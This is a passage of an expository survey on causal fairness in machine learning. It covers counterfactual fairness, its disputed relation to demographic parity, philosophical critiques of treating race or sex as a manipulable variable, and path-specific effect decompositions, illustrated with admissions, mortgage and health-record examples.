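This requirement can detect bias that comparing group rates does not. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year at a low level and 5.8% of those whose classes started at a high level, so demographic parity holds. But few classes in rich neighbourhoods start at a low level, and the system fires 25% of the teachers there who have one. If every teacher had a low-level class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with 4.4% if every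 teacher had a high-level class.

A predictor can be fair on average and still be unfair to individuals. Kusner and colleagues point out that it could discriminate strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half. In the test example, a predictor could return $U+10A$ for people born between January and June and $U-10A$ for everyone else. If half of the people were born in each part of the year, the average effect of group membership would be zero, yet each person's prediction would change by ten points if their group changed.

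### Building a fair predictor

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only the attribute's non-descendants in the causal graph, which are the variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. Step 3 leaves these variables unchanged, so predictions based on them don't change either. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The test score is a descendant of $A$, but the two effects of $A$ cancel out in $X+10A$. Counterfactual fairness covers every route from the attribute to the prediction, whereas some related criteria allow the attribute to affect the prediction through chosen routes.

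The causes of a protected attribute are also non-descendants of it, so the criterion can allow some dubious features. A mother's race influences her child's race but not the other way round, so a predictor could use the mother's race without violating the criterion. Kusner and colleagues answer that a modeller who finds this wrong should protect the mother's race as well.

Race and sex influence so much of a person's life that a typical record contains few non-descendants. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels of causal assumptions:

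- Level 1 uses only recorded non-descendants.
- Level 2 assumes a hidden variable, such as knowledge, that influences the recorded features, and estimates it from the record.
- Level 3 assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus an error, and predicts from the errors. In the test example, $U$ is such an error.

Later methods use the hypothetical version of the person directly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that averages the actual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by the relative size of its group. If the two groups are equally large and the original predictor returns the score, the person who scored 60 in group 1 gets a prediction of $(60+70)/2=65$. In group 0, the same person would have an actual score of 70 and a counterfactual score of 60, so the prediction would also be 65.

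Fair predictions are less accurate when the attribute also affects the outcome. Suppose a student's first-year mark is $U-10A$ plus noise. The test score then predicts the mark correctly on average in both groups. With equally large groups, the best prediction from $U$ alone is $U-5$, which is on average five points too low in group 0 and five points too high in group 1.

Kusner and colleagues accept this drawback because the outcome may itself result from unfair treatment. A qualified person may default on a loan because a prejudiced employer refused them a job. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, concedes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that ignoring real obstacles may not help an applicant who then has to face them. Silva argues that institutions should bear more of the loss when such a loan or university place goes wrong.

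### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from entrance exam (LSAT) score, earlier grade-point average, race and sex. They assumed that race and sex affect both exam score and earlier grades, which left no features for level 1.

| Predictor | What it uses | Root mean squared error |
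|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 3 | What remains of both after subtracting the part that race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| Fair, level 2 | An estimate of the student's knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors had 5 to 6% higher error than the full model. To find out how unfair the full and unaware models were, the researchers fitted the level 2 causal model to the data and used it to simulate students with their actual race or sex and with a changed one. The full model's predictions shifted noticeably when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted model gave sex only a weak effect on the exam score and grades.

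This test shows how unfair the two ordinary predictors would be if the causal model were right. The fair predictors satisfy the criterion by construction. The test provides no evidence that the model is right. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data, and that any such model is provisional.

The level 2 model assumes that knowledge is independent of race, which is doubtful for this survey because everyone in it had already been admitted to law school. If admission depended on both knowledge and race, it was a collider, so the two were probably correlated among these students. The estimates of knowledge, and so the predictions, could then be wrong in ways that differ by race.

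### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity doesn't limit who benefits within a group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits men and women at equal rates but, among the women, takes only those who have faced few barriers. Counterfactual fairness was supposed to protect individuals better. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are nearly equivalent and gave a theorem for each direction.

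The argument that counterfactual fairness implies parity assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Predictions that depend only on those variables then have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for the Berkeley example when there is no confounding.

Silva accepts this direction for simple models, but the implication can fail when something influences both the attribute and the background variables. Suppose where people live affects both group membership and preparation, so that $U$ averages 75 in group 0 and 65 in group 1. The predictor $X+10A$ is still counterfactually fair, since changing a person's group would not change their $U$. But its average prediction is ten points lower in group 1, which violates parity.

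Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, as the test example shows. Let $U$ be independent of $A$ and symmetrically distributed around 70. Suppose a predictor returns $U$ in group 0 and $140-U$ in group 1, which it can do from the record alone by returning the score in group 0 and 130 minus the score in group 1. Both groups get the same distribution of predictions, so parity holds. Yet a person with $U=80$ would get 80 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, where the best-prepared people get the lowest predictions.

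Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem says that anyone can modify a predictor that satisfies parity so that it becomes counterfactually fair. The modification consists of choosing a new causal model, in which the predictor's own output is the background variable. Call this output $V$. In the example, the new model is

$$X=V\ \text{ in group 0},\qquad X=130-V\ \text{ in group 1}.$$

Changing the group leaves $V$ unchanged, so the predictor is fair according to the new model. This model fits the scores as well as the original one. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish the two models, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. But the models give different counterfactual scores for the same person. Someone who scored 70 in group 1 would have scored 80 in group 0 according to the original model, and 60 according to the new one.

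Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Silva replies that a background variable must represent something that actually influences the features, which a quantity computed from the predictor does not. This seems right, because the criterion is useful only if the causal model comes from knowledge about the world. If we may derive the causal model from the predictor, every predictor that satisfies parity counts as counterfactually fair, including one that ranks group 1 backwards.

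The same argument exposes a weakness in counterfactual fairness, which Silva also stresses. Even the conclusion that $X+10A$ is counterfactually fair depends on the assumption that being in group 1 lowers every person's score by exactly ten points, which no data can confirm. Suppose instead that the scores a person would get in the two groups are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Someone who scored 70 in group 1 is ten points above that group's average of 60. In group 0, such people would score 75 on average, only five points above that group's average of 70. The predictor $X+10A$ gives 80 in the actual case and an average of 75 in the hypothetical one, so it now fails the criterion, although it still satisfies parity and the observed scores could be the same as before.

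Rosenblatt and Witter also proposed that fair predictions should preserve the order of people within each group, which excludes the reversed predictor. In the original test example, a predictor that satisfies parity and preserves the order of the scores gives the same result to everyone with the same $U$, so it is counterfactually fair. This requires a single background variable that raises the score in both groups. In their experiments, two simple algorithms that satisfy parity and preserve order were fairer, more accurate and faster than the three methods from the original paper. Silva objects that Rosenblatt and Witter's version of level 1 merely left out the protected attributes, the approach Kusner and colleagues had rejected.

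Some later work treats the equivalence as established, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites it as a reason not to use counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a narrower result for a particular causal model, in which the hypothetical person gets fresh random noise. In that model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people who share the value of a further variable. Designers can therefore reuse existing methods for demographic parity, but they need the causal model to define that variable.

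### Can we change only a person's race or sex?

Step 2 of the calculation changes the attribute and leaves the other equations alone. Courts sometimes reason similarly. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling that tests for job discrimination by varying one factor and checking whether the outcome differs. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because "discrimination" both describes and condemns an act. Identifying it therefore requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices. Most earlier critics had objected instead that nobody can manipulate a person's race.

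Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use this to object to causal graphs. These graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each causal mechanism can change without altering the others. The assumption makes sense when cause and effect exist independently, like a stone and the window it breaks, but not for a category and the things that constitute it.

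Using religion as an analogy, they argue that belief in papal infallibility is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic. An individual Catholic may reject the belief, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. A causal graph that treats Mass as one effect of Catholicism would imply that this change leaves everything else about the category the same.

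Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in the same way. In the usual graph of Berkeley admissions, sex influences the choice of department. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. If we ask how the university would treat women in a world where women applied to mathematics as often as men, we are asking about a category with a different meaning. The answer may not tell us whether the university discriminates in the actual world.

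They also compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes do not affect people's standing in society.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply similar objections to counterfactual fairness and ask which theory of race it needs. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If history and power relations create races, we cannot vary a person's race without also varying that history and those relations. The remaining option is to treat race as a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They also point out that the hypothetical person must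 be similar to the actual one, and that people with different social backgrounds may disagree about which similarities matter.

The problem in the test example is what $U$ means. If $A$ is race and preparation depends on schooling, someone of another race might have gone to a different school and prepared differently. We could make preparation a descendant of $A$, but if schooling is part of what race is, no arrow describes the relation correctly.

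Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that we still need to know what race is before we can say what somebody perceives. They do not reject all uses of counterfactuals, but they want designers to state which theory of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by reducing race to a variable.

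### Perceived attributes and the timing of the change

In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) build on Greiner and Rubin (2011) to develop the idea of perceived race into a general method. They study what happens when a particular decision-maker perceives an attribute such as race or gender differently at a particular time. For example, a recruiter can take the same application to be from a man or a woman without any change to the applicant's past. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment of this kind and found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

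What the analyst may hold fixed depends on when the decision-maker perceives gender. Suppose an interviewer marks women down. The interview score comes after the interviewer perceives the applicant's gender, so it is part of the effect. An analyst who holds the score fixed, by comparing men and women with equal scores, will miss the discrimination, and the final hiring decisions may look fair.

Without an experiment, the method needs further assumptions. There must be no hidden confounder of the perceived attribute and the decision. The groups must also overlap in their other characteristics. If all the women who apply have doctorates and all the men have only master's degrees, the analyst cannot separate the effect of gender from that of education. If a name and a postcode both signal race but affect the recruiter differently, the analyst needs data that distinguish them. Otherwise, the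 analyst can estimate only an average of the two effects.

Choosing a late time can also reverse the verdict on a predictor. Take the person in group 1 who scored 60, and compare a change of group at birth with a change in the group that an admissions officer perceives on opening the file:

| When the group changes | Score in the hypothetical case | Predictor $X$ | Predictor $X+10A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
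| At birth | 70 | 60 becomes 70: fails | Stays at 70: passes |
| When the officer opens the file | 60 | Stays at 60: passes | 70 becomes 60: fails |

With the later time, leaving the attribute out is enough for fairness, and correcting for the ten-point disadvantage counts as unfair. Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that a late time hides earlier discrimination. They consider this appropriate for judging a single employer, since American anti-discrimination law does not hold employers liable for what schools did, and an employer who tries to correct for it may be sued for reverse discrimination. A university that wants to avoid passing on earlier disadvantages would overlook them if it used the later time.

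Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that perceived race can be separated from everything else a decision-maker perceives. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a shove as violent when the person shoving was Black. They also imagine a society that believes in witches, where a researcher shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, with or without a pointed hat and warts. The researcher may think only the woman's status as a witch varies, but some viewers see a witch casting a spell and others see a woman talking to herself.

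The same difficulty arises in studies of prosecutors, where researchers often try to hold a defendant's criminal record and social class fixed. Black-sounding names lead people to make assumptions about both. If those assumptions are part of perceiving race, removing their influence removes part of the effect the researchers set out to measure. Researchers may have good reasons for removing it, but those reasons are moral judgments about which differences justify different treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend these judgments.

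Mossé and colleagues defend causal models in another way, using the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Turning a crimson object blue also changes its shade, but its being red still causes the pecking, because every shade of red has the same effect. In their account, race likewise summarizes more specific features such as ancestry, appearance, name and social position, and changing race means changing some of these features. Race and its constituents belong to two models at different levels of detail, so neither has to cause the other, and the problem with modularity disappears.

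This works only if the different ways of changing race have about the same effect on the outcome. If changing a name has one effect and changing both a name and a school has another, "the effect of race" has no single value, and the analyst must choose one change and justify it. The choice also determines which features may appear as effects of race in a causal graph. An arrow from race to an exam score is easier to defend than an arrow from race to housing or employment, because some theories count housing and employment as part of race itself.

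## Fair and unfair causal pathways

Counterfactual fairness forbids a protected attribute from influencing a prediction through any causal route. This is too strict for some decisions. At Berkeley, sex influenced admission mainly through the choice of department, and a university may think it reasonable for oversubscribed departments to reject a larger share of applicants, regardless of who applies. Several criteria therefore treat each route in the causal graph separately. To apply them, someone has to decide which routes are fair, and an analyst has to estimate how much each route contributes to a disparity.

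### Splitting an admissions gap

Suppose a university has a large and a small department, and its applicants belong to two groups:

| | Share of group 0 applying | Admitted from group 0 | Share of group 1 applying | Admitted from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large department | 80% | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Small department | 20% | 20% | 80% | 15% |

The university admits 52% of group 0 and 23% of group 1, a gap of 29 points. If group 0 applicants kept their department choices but departments treated them like group 1, their admission rate would be $0.8\times55\%+0.2\times15\%=47\%$. Only how departments treat applicants has changed, so this 5-point drop is a direct effect of group membership. The remaining 24 points, from 47% to 23%, come from the groups' different department choices and are an indirect effect, with department as the mediator.

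In symbols, let $Y(a,M(a'))$ be the decision on an applicant whom the university treats as a member of group $a$ and who chooses a department as they would in group $a'$. Then

$$\text{direct}=E[Y(1,M(0))]-E[Y(0,M(0))],\qquad \text{indirect}=E[Y(1,M(1))]-E[Y(1,M(0))].$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but the split can depend on which group's choice of departments we hold fixed. Suppose the large department treated both groups alike and the small one admitted only 10% of group 1. The direct effect would be 2 points if both groups chose departments as group 0 does, and 8 points if both chose as group 1 does.

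### Who decides which part is fair

We can't tell from this calculation whether the 24 points are fair. Members of group 1 may simply prefer the small department's subject. Their teachers may have talked them out of the mathematics courses that the large department requires. Or the university may fund few places in the subjects that group 1 likes. The table would be the same in all three cases, but most people would judge their fairness differently.

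Researchers disagree about Berkeley in the same way. Kaddour and colleagues call the effect of sex through department choice "not unfair", while the original researchers traced women's choices to upbringing and schooling. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, say only that using department choice might be acceptable. They connect the question to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment concerns the use of the protected attribute in a decision, which corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that harm a group. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and whether a given mediator qualifies is a legal question.

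Sometimes people want to allow the direct route. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that considers race directly, as affirmative action, but wants to block the influence of race through culturally biased tests. For such cases, *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) suggests requiring a minimum effect along the approved paths.

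### Unresolved and proxy discrimination

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) make the moral judgement about variables. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In the admissions example, if department choice is resolving, only the direct path counts as discrimination. If no variable is resolving, the criterion forbids every directed path and becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity.

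They also define a more permissive criterion, which accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. A predictor $R$ shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy $Q$ if

$$P(R\mid do(Q=q))=P(R\mid do(Q=q'))\quad\text{for all }q,q'.$$

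If we labelled department choice a proxy, this criterion would forbid the 24-point route and permit the 5-point one. One advantage of the criterion is that changing a name is easier to imagine than changing a person's race. Other writers use the term "proxy discrimination" differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on correlation, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear definition.

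Leaving the proxy out of the model is not enough if it influences other features. Take a linear model with independent noise of variance one and an attribute $A$ that also has variance one:

$$Q=A+N_Q,\qquad X=A+Q+N_X.$$

If somebody raises the proxy $Q$ by one, a predictor that uses only $X$ rises by one, while the predictor $X-Q$ does not change. $X-Q$ still depends on $A$ through the arrow $A\to X$, which the criterion permits. An analyst might instead regress $X$ on $Q$ and subtract the fitted value, but $A$ raises both variables, so the regression slope is 1.5. Raising the proxy by one then lowers the resulting predictor, $X-1.5Q$, by 0.5.

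Removing unresolved discrimination may require using the protected attribute $A$. If $Q$ in the same model is a resolving variable, the predictor $X-A$ depends on $A$ only through $Q$, which is allowed. Without access to $A$, Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure has to drop $X$, which also discards the acceptable information in it.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that observed data cannot generally reveal unresolved discrimination. Their proof compares two causal models. In the first, the attribute $A$ influences a feature $X_1$, which influences the outcome, and the best score for predicting the outcome is $X_1$. In the second, $A$ influences the outcome, which influences a feature $X_2$, and the best score is $A+X_2$. In both models, $X_1$ equals $A+X_2$ and the variables have the same joint distribution. If $X_1$ is resolving, the score is acceptable in the first model and discriminatory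 in the second, yet every group fairness metric has the same value in both. The proof relies on exact numerical coincidences, which many causal methods assume do not occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors.

### Path-specific fairness

A single variable can carry both acceptable and unacceptable influences. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' main example, race affects pupils' educational opportunities, which affect their test scores in two ways. Better schooling improves preparation, while access to test coaching raises the score without improving preparation. A committee may accept the first influence and reject the second, so it would be wrong to label the test score as either a resolving variable or a proxy.

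Path-specific fairness changes the attribute along the unfair paths only. In the section on counterfactual fairness, members of group 1 lost ten points on a test. Suppose now that six of these points come from weaker preparation $M$ and four from a lack of coaching:

$$M=U-6A,\qquad T=M-4A.$$

Changing the group along every path still turns a score of 60 in group 1 into 70. If we change it only along the coaching path, preparation stays at $M=64$, so the score becomes 64.

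Let $\Pi$ be the set of unfair paths and $D_{\Pi,A,a'}$ the decision when only these paths carry the hypothetical value $a'$. Path-specific fairness requires

$$E[D_{\Pi,A,a'}\mid W]=E[D\mid W],$$

where $W$ is the information about a person for which the equality has to hold. If $\Pi$ contains every path and $W$ is the whole record, this is counterfactual fairness.

Nabi and Shpitser enforce a limit on the unfair effect while fitting a model of the data. They choose the parameters $\alpha$ that solve

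$$\max_\alpha\ \mathcal L(\mathcal D;\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \epsilon_l\le\hat g(\mathcal D)\le\epsilon_u,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the likelihood of the data $\mathcal D$ and $\hat g$ is the estimated effect along the unfair paths. The fitted model describes a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the limits allow. New applicants still come from the real world, though, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains that the model's user must first translate their features into the fair world. Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), corrects the features directly, as when we replaced 60 with 64. This keeps the fair information in features that unfair paths have affected, but it requires inferring hidden variables such as $U$, for which Chiappa uses deep learning.

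### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

So far we have assumed that the groups differ only because of group membership. A gap can also arise because another variable affects both membership and the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore sort the variables into the attribute $A$, mediators $M$, confounders $Z$ and the outcome $Y$. The analyst doesn't need to know the arrows among the mediators or among the confounders.

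Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, restate the resulting formulas. For a change from group 0 to group 1,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{DE}&=P(Y(1,M(0))=1\mid A=0)-P(Y(0,M(0))=1\mid A=0),\\
\mathrm{IE}&=P(Y(1,M(0))=1\mid A=0)-P(Y(1,M(1))=1\mid A=0),\\
\mathrm{SE}&=P(Y(1)=1\mid A=0)-P(Y(1)=1\mid A=1),
\end{aligned}$$

and the observed gap is

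$$P(Y=1\mid A=1)-P(Y=1\mid A=0)=\mathrm{DE}-\mathrm{IE}-\mathrm{SE}.$$

The spurious effect SE compares the two groups after giving everybody the attribute value 1, so the attribute doesn't cause any difference that remains. In the admissions example, DE is −5 points, IE is 24 and SE is 0, which gives a gap of −29. IE is positive because it measures the change from group 1's choices back to group 0's. Now suppose that living in a city raises everyone's chance of admission by 10 points, and that for historical reasons 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 live in cities. Then SE is 3 points and the gap widens to −32.

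These effects can remain even when overall admission rates are equal. If the departments admitted 84% and 44% of their applicants from group 1, the university would admit 52% of both groups. But each department would favour group 1 by 24 points, offsetting the 24 points that group 1 loses through its choice of departments. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that closing the overall gap during training is almost never enough to control the separate effects.

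Edström and colleagues add that a fair predictor should keep the legitimate differences. They require the protected attribute to have no effect along forbidden paths and the same effect as in the data along allowed ones. If department choice is legitimate, predicted admission rates in the original example should differ by 24 points. Their version uses derivatives, so it also works for continuous attributes such as age. They also propose a compromise for cases where no predictor can meet both requirements.

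| Criterion | What it forbids | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination | Any path from the attribute to the prediction that avoids the resolving variables | The causal graph and which variables are resolving |
| No proxy discrimination | Any overall effect of a proxy on the prediction | The proxies and their effects on the other features |
| Limited path-specific effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | A large average effect along unfair paths | The graph, the unfair paths and enough data or assumptions to estimate the effect |
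| Path-specific counterfactual fairness (Chiappa) | Any change in a person's prediction when the attribute changes along unfair paths | The same, plus equations from which to infer the person's hidden variables |
| No direct, indirect or spurious effect (Plečko and Bareinboim) | Each effect separately, unless a necessity justifies it | Which variables are mediators and which are confounders |

### When the effects can be estimated

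Nobody observes an applicant whom the university treats as a member of group 1 but who chose a department as a member of group 0. Under certain conditions we can still calculate the average outcome for such applicants from ordinary data:

$$E[Y(a,M(a'))]=\sum_z\sum_m E[Y\mid A=a,M=m,Z=z]\;P(m\mid A=a',Z=z)\;P(z).$$

Without confounders, this is the sum that gave 47% above. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conditions. Among people with the same $Z$, no hidden variable may affect any two of group, mediator and outcome. The groups must also overlap, so that each department has comparable applicants from both.

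Hidden causes of both mediator and outcome are the hardest to rule out. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are strong, the departments can see this but the analyst can't, and neither department discriminates:

| | Strong applicants in group 0 | Strong applicants in group 1 | Admitted if strong | Admitted if weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large department | 42.5% | 30% | 83% | 43% |
| Small department | 80% | 55% | 24% | 4% |

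These numbers produce exactly the same admission rates as the original example. The formula still gives a direct effect of 5 points, but the true effect is zero. Department choice is a collider here, so group and strength are correlated among applicants to the same department. Randomly assigning people to groups would not remove the problem.

Makhlouf and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if all models with the same graph and the same observable probabilities give it the same value. The direct effect here is not identifiable once we allow for hidden strength, since it could be 5 points or zero. An analyst can still calculate bounds, but they may be wide. Suppose group membership is unconfounded and nobody who would choose the small department as a member of group 0 would choose the large one as a member of group 1. The admissions data are then consistent with anything from a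 41-point disadvantage to a 31-point advantage for group 1 within departments.

Yan and colleagues study a different unknown, the share of people harmed. Even with no hidden confounding, an average direct effect of 5 points doesn't tell us how many applicants would lose a place if departments treated them as members of group 1. If applicants chose departments as group 0 does, the share could be between 5% and 40%, because gains for others may offset the losses. Yan and colleagues derive the narrowest possible bounds of this kind for treatments such as chemotherapy. They tighten these bounds by calculating them among people with similar characteristics before averaging.

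### Mortgages, health records and heart failure

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) studied 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. In a sample of 30,000 applications, the estimated gap after adjusting for neighbourhood was 7.9 percentage points. About 1.9 points were direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) and 6.1 were indirect (4.1 to 8.0), through income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-property-value ratio. The debt-to-income ratio accounted for the largest share of the indirect effect.

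Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination and says the method remains valid when hidden causes affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The proof does not support this. It assumes that the rejection rate among applicants with certain finances equals the rate that would result from giving people those finances, which is wrong if such hidden causes exist. The example with strong and weak applicants meets the paper's stated assumptions, yet the method would give an estimate of 5 points of discrimination when there is none. The credit scores are also a weakness because the study inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for rejection for the others. This mediator therefore depends partly on the decision it should help explain. Most of the gap may well run through applicants' finances, but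 the estimate of direct discrimination is fragile.

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, compared effects in health records with effects in the predictions of models trained on them. They used data from a New York medical centre with 5.3 million patients and, for schizophrenia, Medicaid data on 25 million people. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points, whatever its direction:

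| Disease and groups compared | Direct, data | Direct, model | Indirect, data | Indirect, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 |
| Lupus, men and women | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes, Black and white patients | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Schizophrenia, Black and white patients | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models worsen the disparities. Part of the increase may come from the threshold they used to turn predicted risks into yes-or-no predictions. They chose the one that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, which for an uncommon disease usually flags many more people than will develop it. More positive predictions allow larger differences between groups.

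No single remedy worked best for all four diseases. For heart attacks, one method removed the direct effect and lowered the AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.809, but an indirect effect of about 11 points remained. Dropping the features that differed most between men and women reduced the indirect effect to 2.7 points but lowered the AUROC to 0.695. For lupus, leaving out race and gender gave the highest AUROC but more than doubled the estimated direct effect. That increase is odd because a model that isn't given gender can't respond to it when its inputs are held fixed. The researchers had estimated effects from a reduced set of features to limit statistical error, so the "direct" effect probably reflects information about gender in the features they left out.

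The causal graph matters as much as the estimation method. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, analyzed the effect of gender on death among 299 patients with heart failure. The direct effect was −6.9 points with a graph an expert drew and +3.2 points with a graph the FCI algorithm inferred from the data. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals are weak evidence, since neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero, and with the expert's graph the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39 points. The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Every mediator in the expert's graph except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, became a confounder in the FCI graph. None of the four algorithms tested found more than 10 of the expert's 27 links. The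 expert's graph is not a reliable standard either, because it contains loops, which the theory excludes.

Changing a single arrow in a causal graph can be enough to change a decision. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, simulated two loan officers who judged the same applicants from a German credit data set but whose causal graphs differed by one arrow. The officers disagreed on 21.7% of the loans, and the gap in approval rates between the sexes was 59 percentage points for one and 17 for the other.

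### What causal fairness constraints cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what happens when a decision-maker has to satisfy a causal criterion. They simulated a college with 100,000 applicants that sees only race and test scores and can admit a fixed share of them. Everyone with a stake in the decision values graduates, but they differ in how much they value admitting members of a disadvantaged group. The value of admitting a person with record $x$ is

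$$u(x)=P(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{disadvantaged group}],\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

For each causal criterion, the researchers found the best policy that satisfies it when $\lambda=1/4$. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so everyone would prefer it, whatever their $\lambda$.

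Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness for the coaching path, the best permitted policy was a lottery that ignored test scores. Consider the applicants with the highest chance of admission. If their race were different, their scores would cover every score possible in the other group. Fairness requires their average chance of admission to stay the same, which can happen only if everyone in the other group also has the highest chance. The same argument applies in reverse, so all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

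More generally, the researchers prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness or either of two related criteria is worse for every stakeholder than some alternative. One of these criteria, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. An efficient policy admits everyone above some threshold in each group. Once we set one group's threshold, we must choose the other's to equalize admission rates among applicants who would graduate. The rates among those who would not graduate would then be equal only by coincidence. The researchers prove the same result for ordinary equalized odds, so this problem is not specific to causal criteria.

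The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and rank applicants within each group in the same order. It also assumes that no large number of applicants have exactly the same value. The general theorem does not cover a less demanding criterion, which requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. That criterion still fails in a common case where the disadvantaged group has lower graduation rates.

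The lottery result needs stronger assumptions. It does not hold if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, as in the ten-point example, because thresholds ten points apart then satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unrealistic. The result also does not hold when $W$ contains less than the full record, although policies that satisfy the criterion are typically still worse for every stakeholder.

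A supporter of causal criteria might object to the list of stakeholders, all of whom care only about who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision along a certain path has a preference that $u$ leaves out, and may accept fewer graduates to avoid that wrong. The alternatives that beat the fair policies can also set different thresholds for different races, which the law may forbid. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The theorem does not show that a policy without access to race would do better than the causally fair one.

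The result also does not count against using these effects for diagnosis. If a university finds a 5-point direct effect, it can examine how its departments read applications, even if it does not require its admissions policy to satisfy any fairness criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences, which also requires causal knowledge because a university has to estimate how admission would change each applicant's chance of graduating.

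## When a fair predictor is also a robust one

A causal fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate on data like its training data, because it keeps the model from using some of the information there. In a new environment, the same constraint can make the model more accurate if the protected attribute and the outcome were correlated only because of how the training data came about.

### Counterfactual invariance

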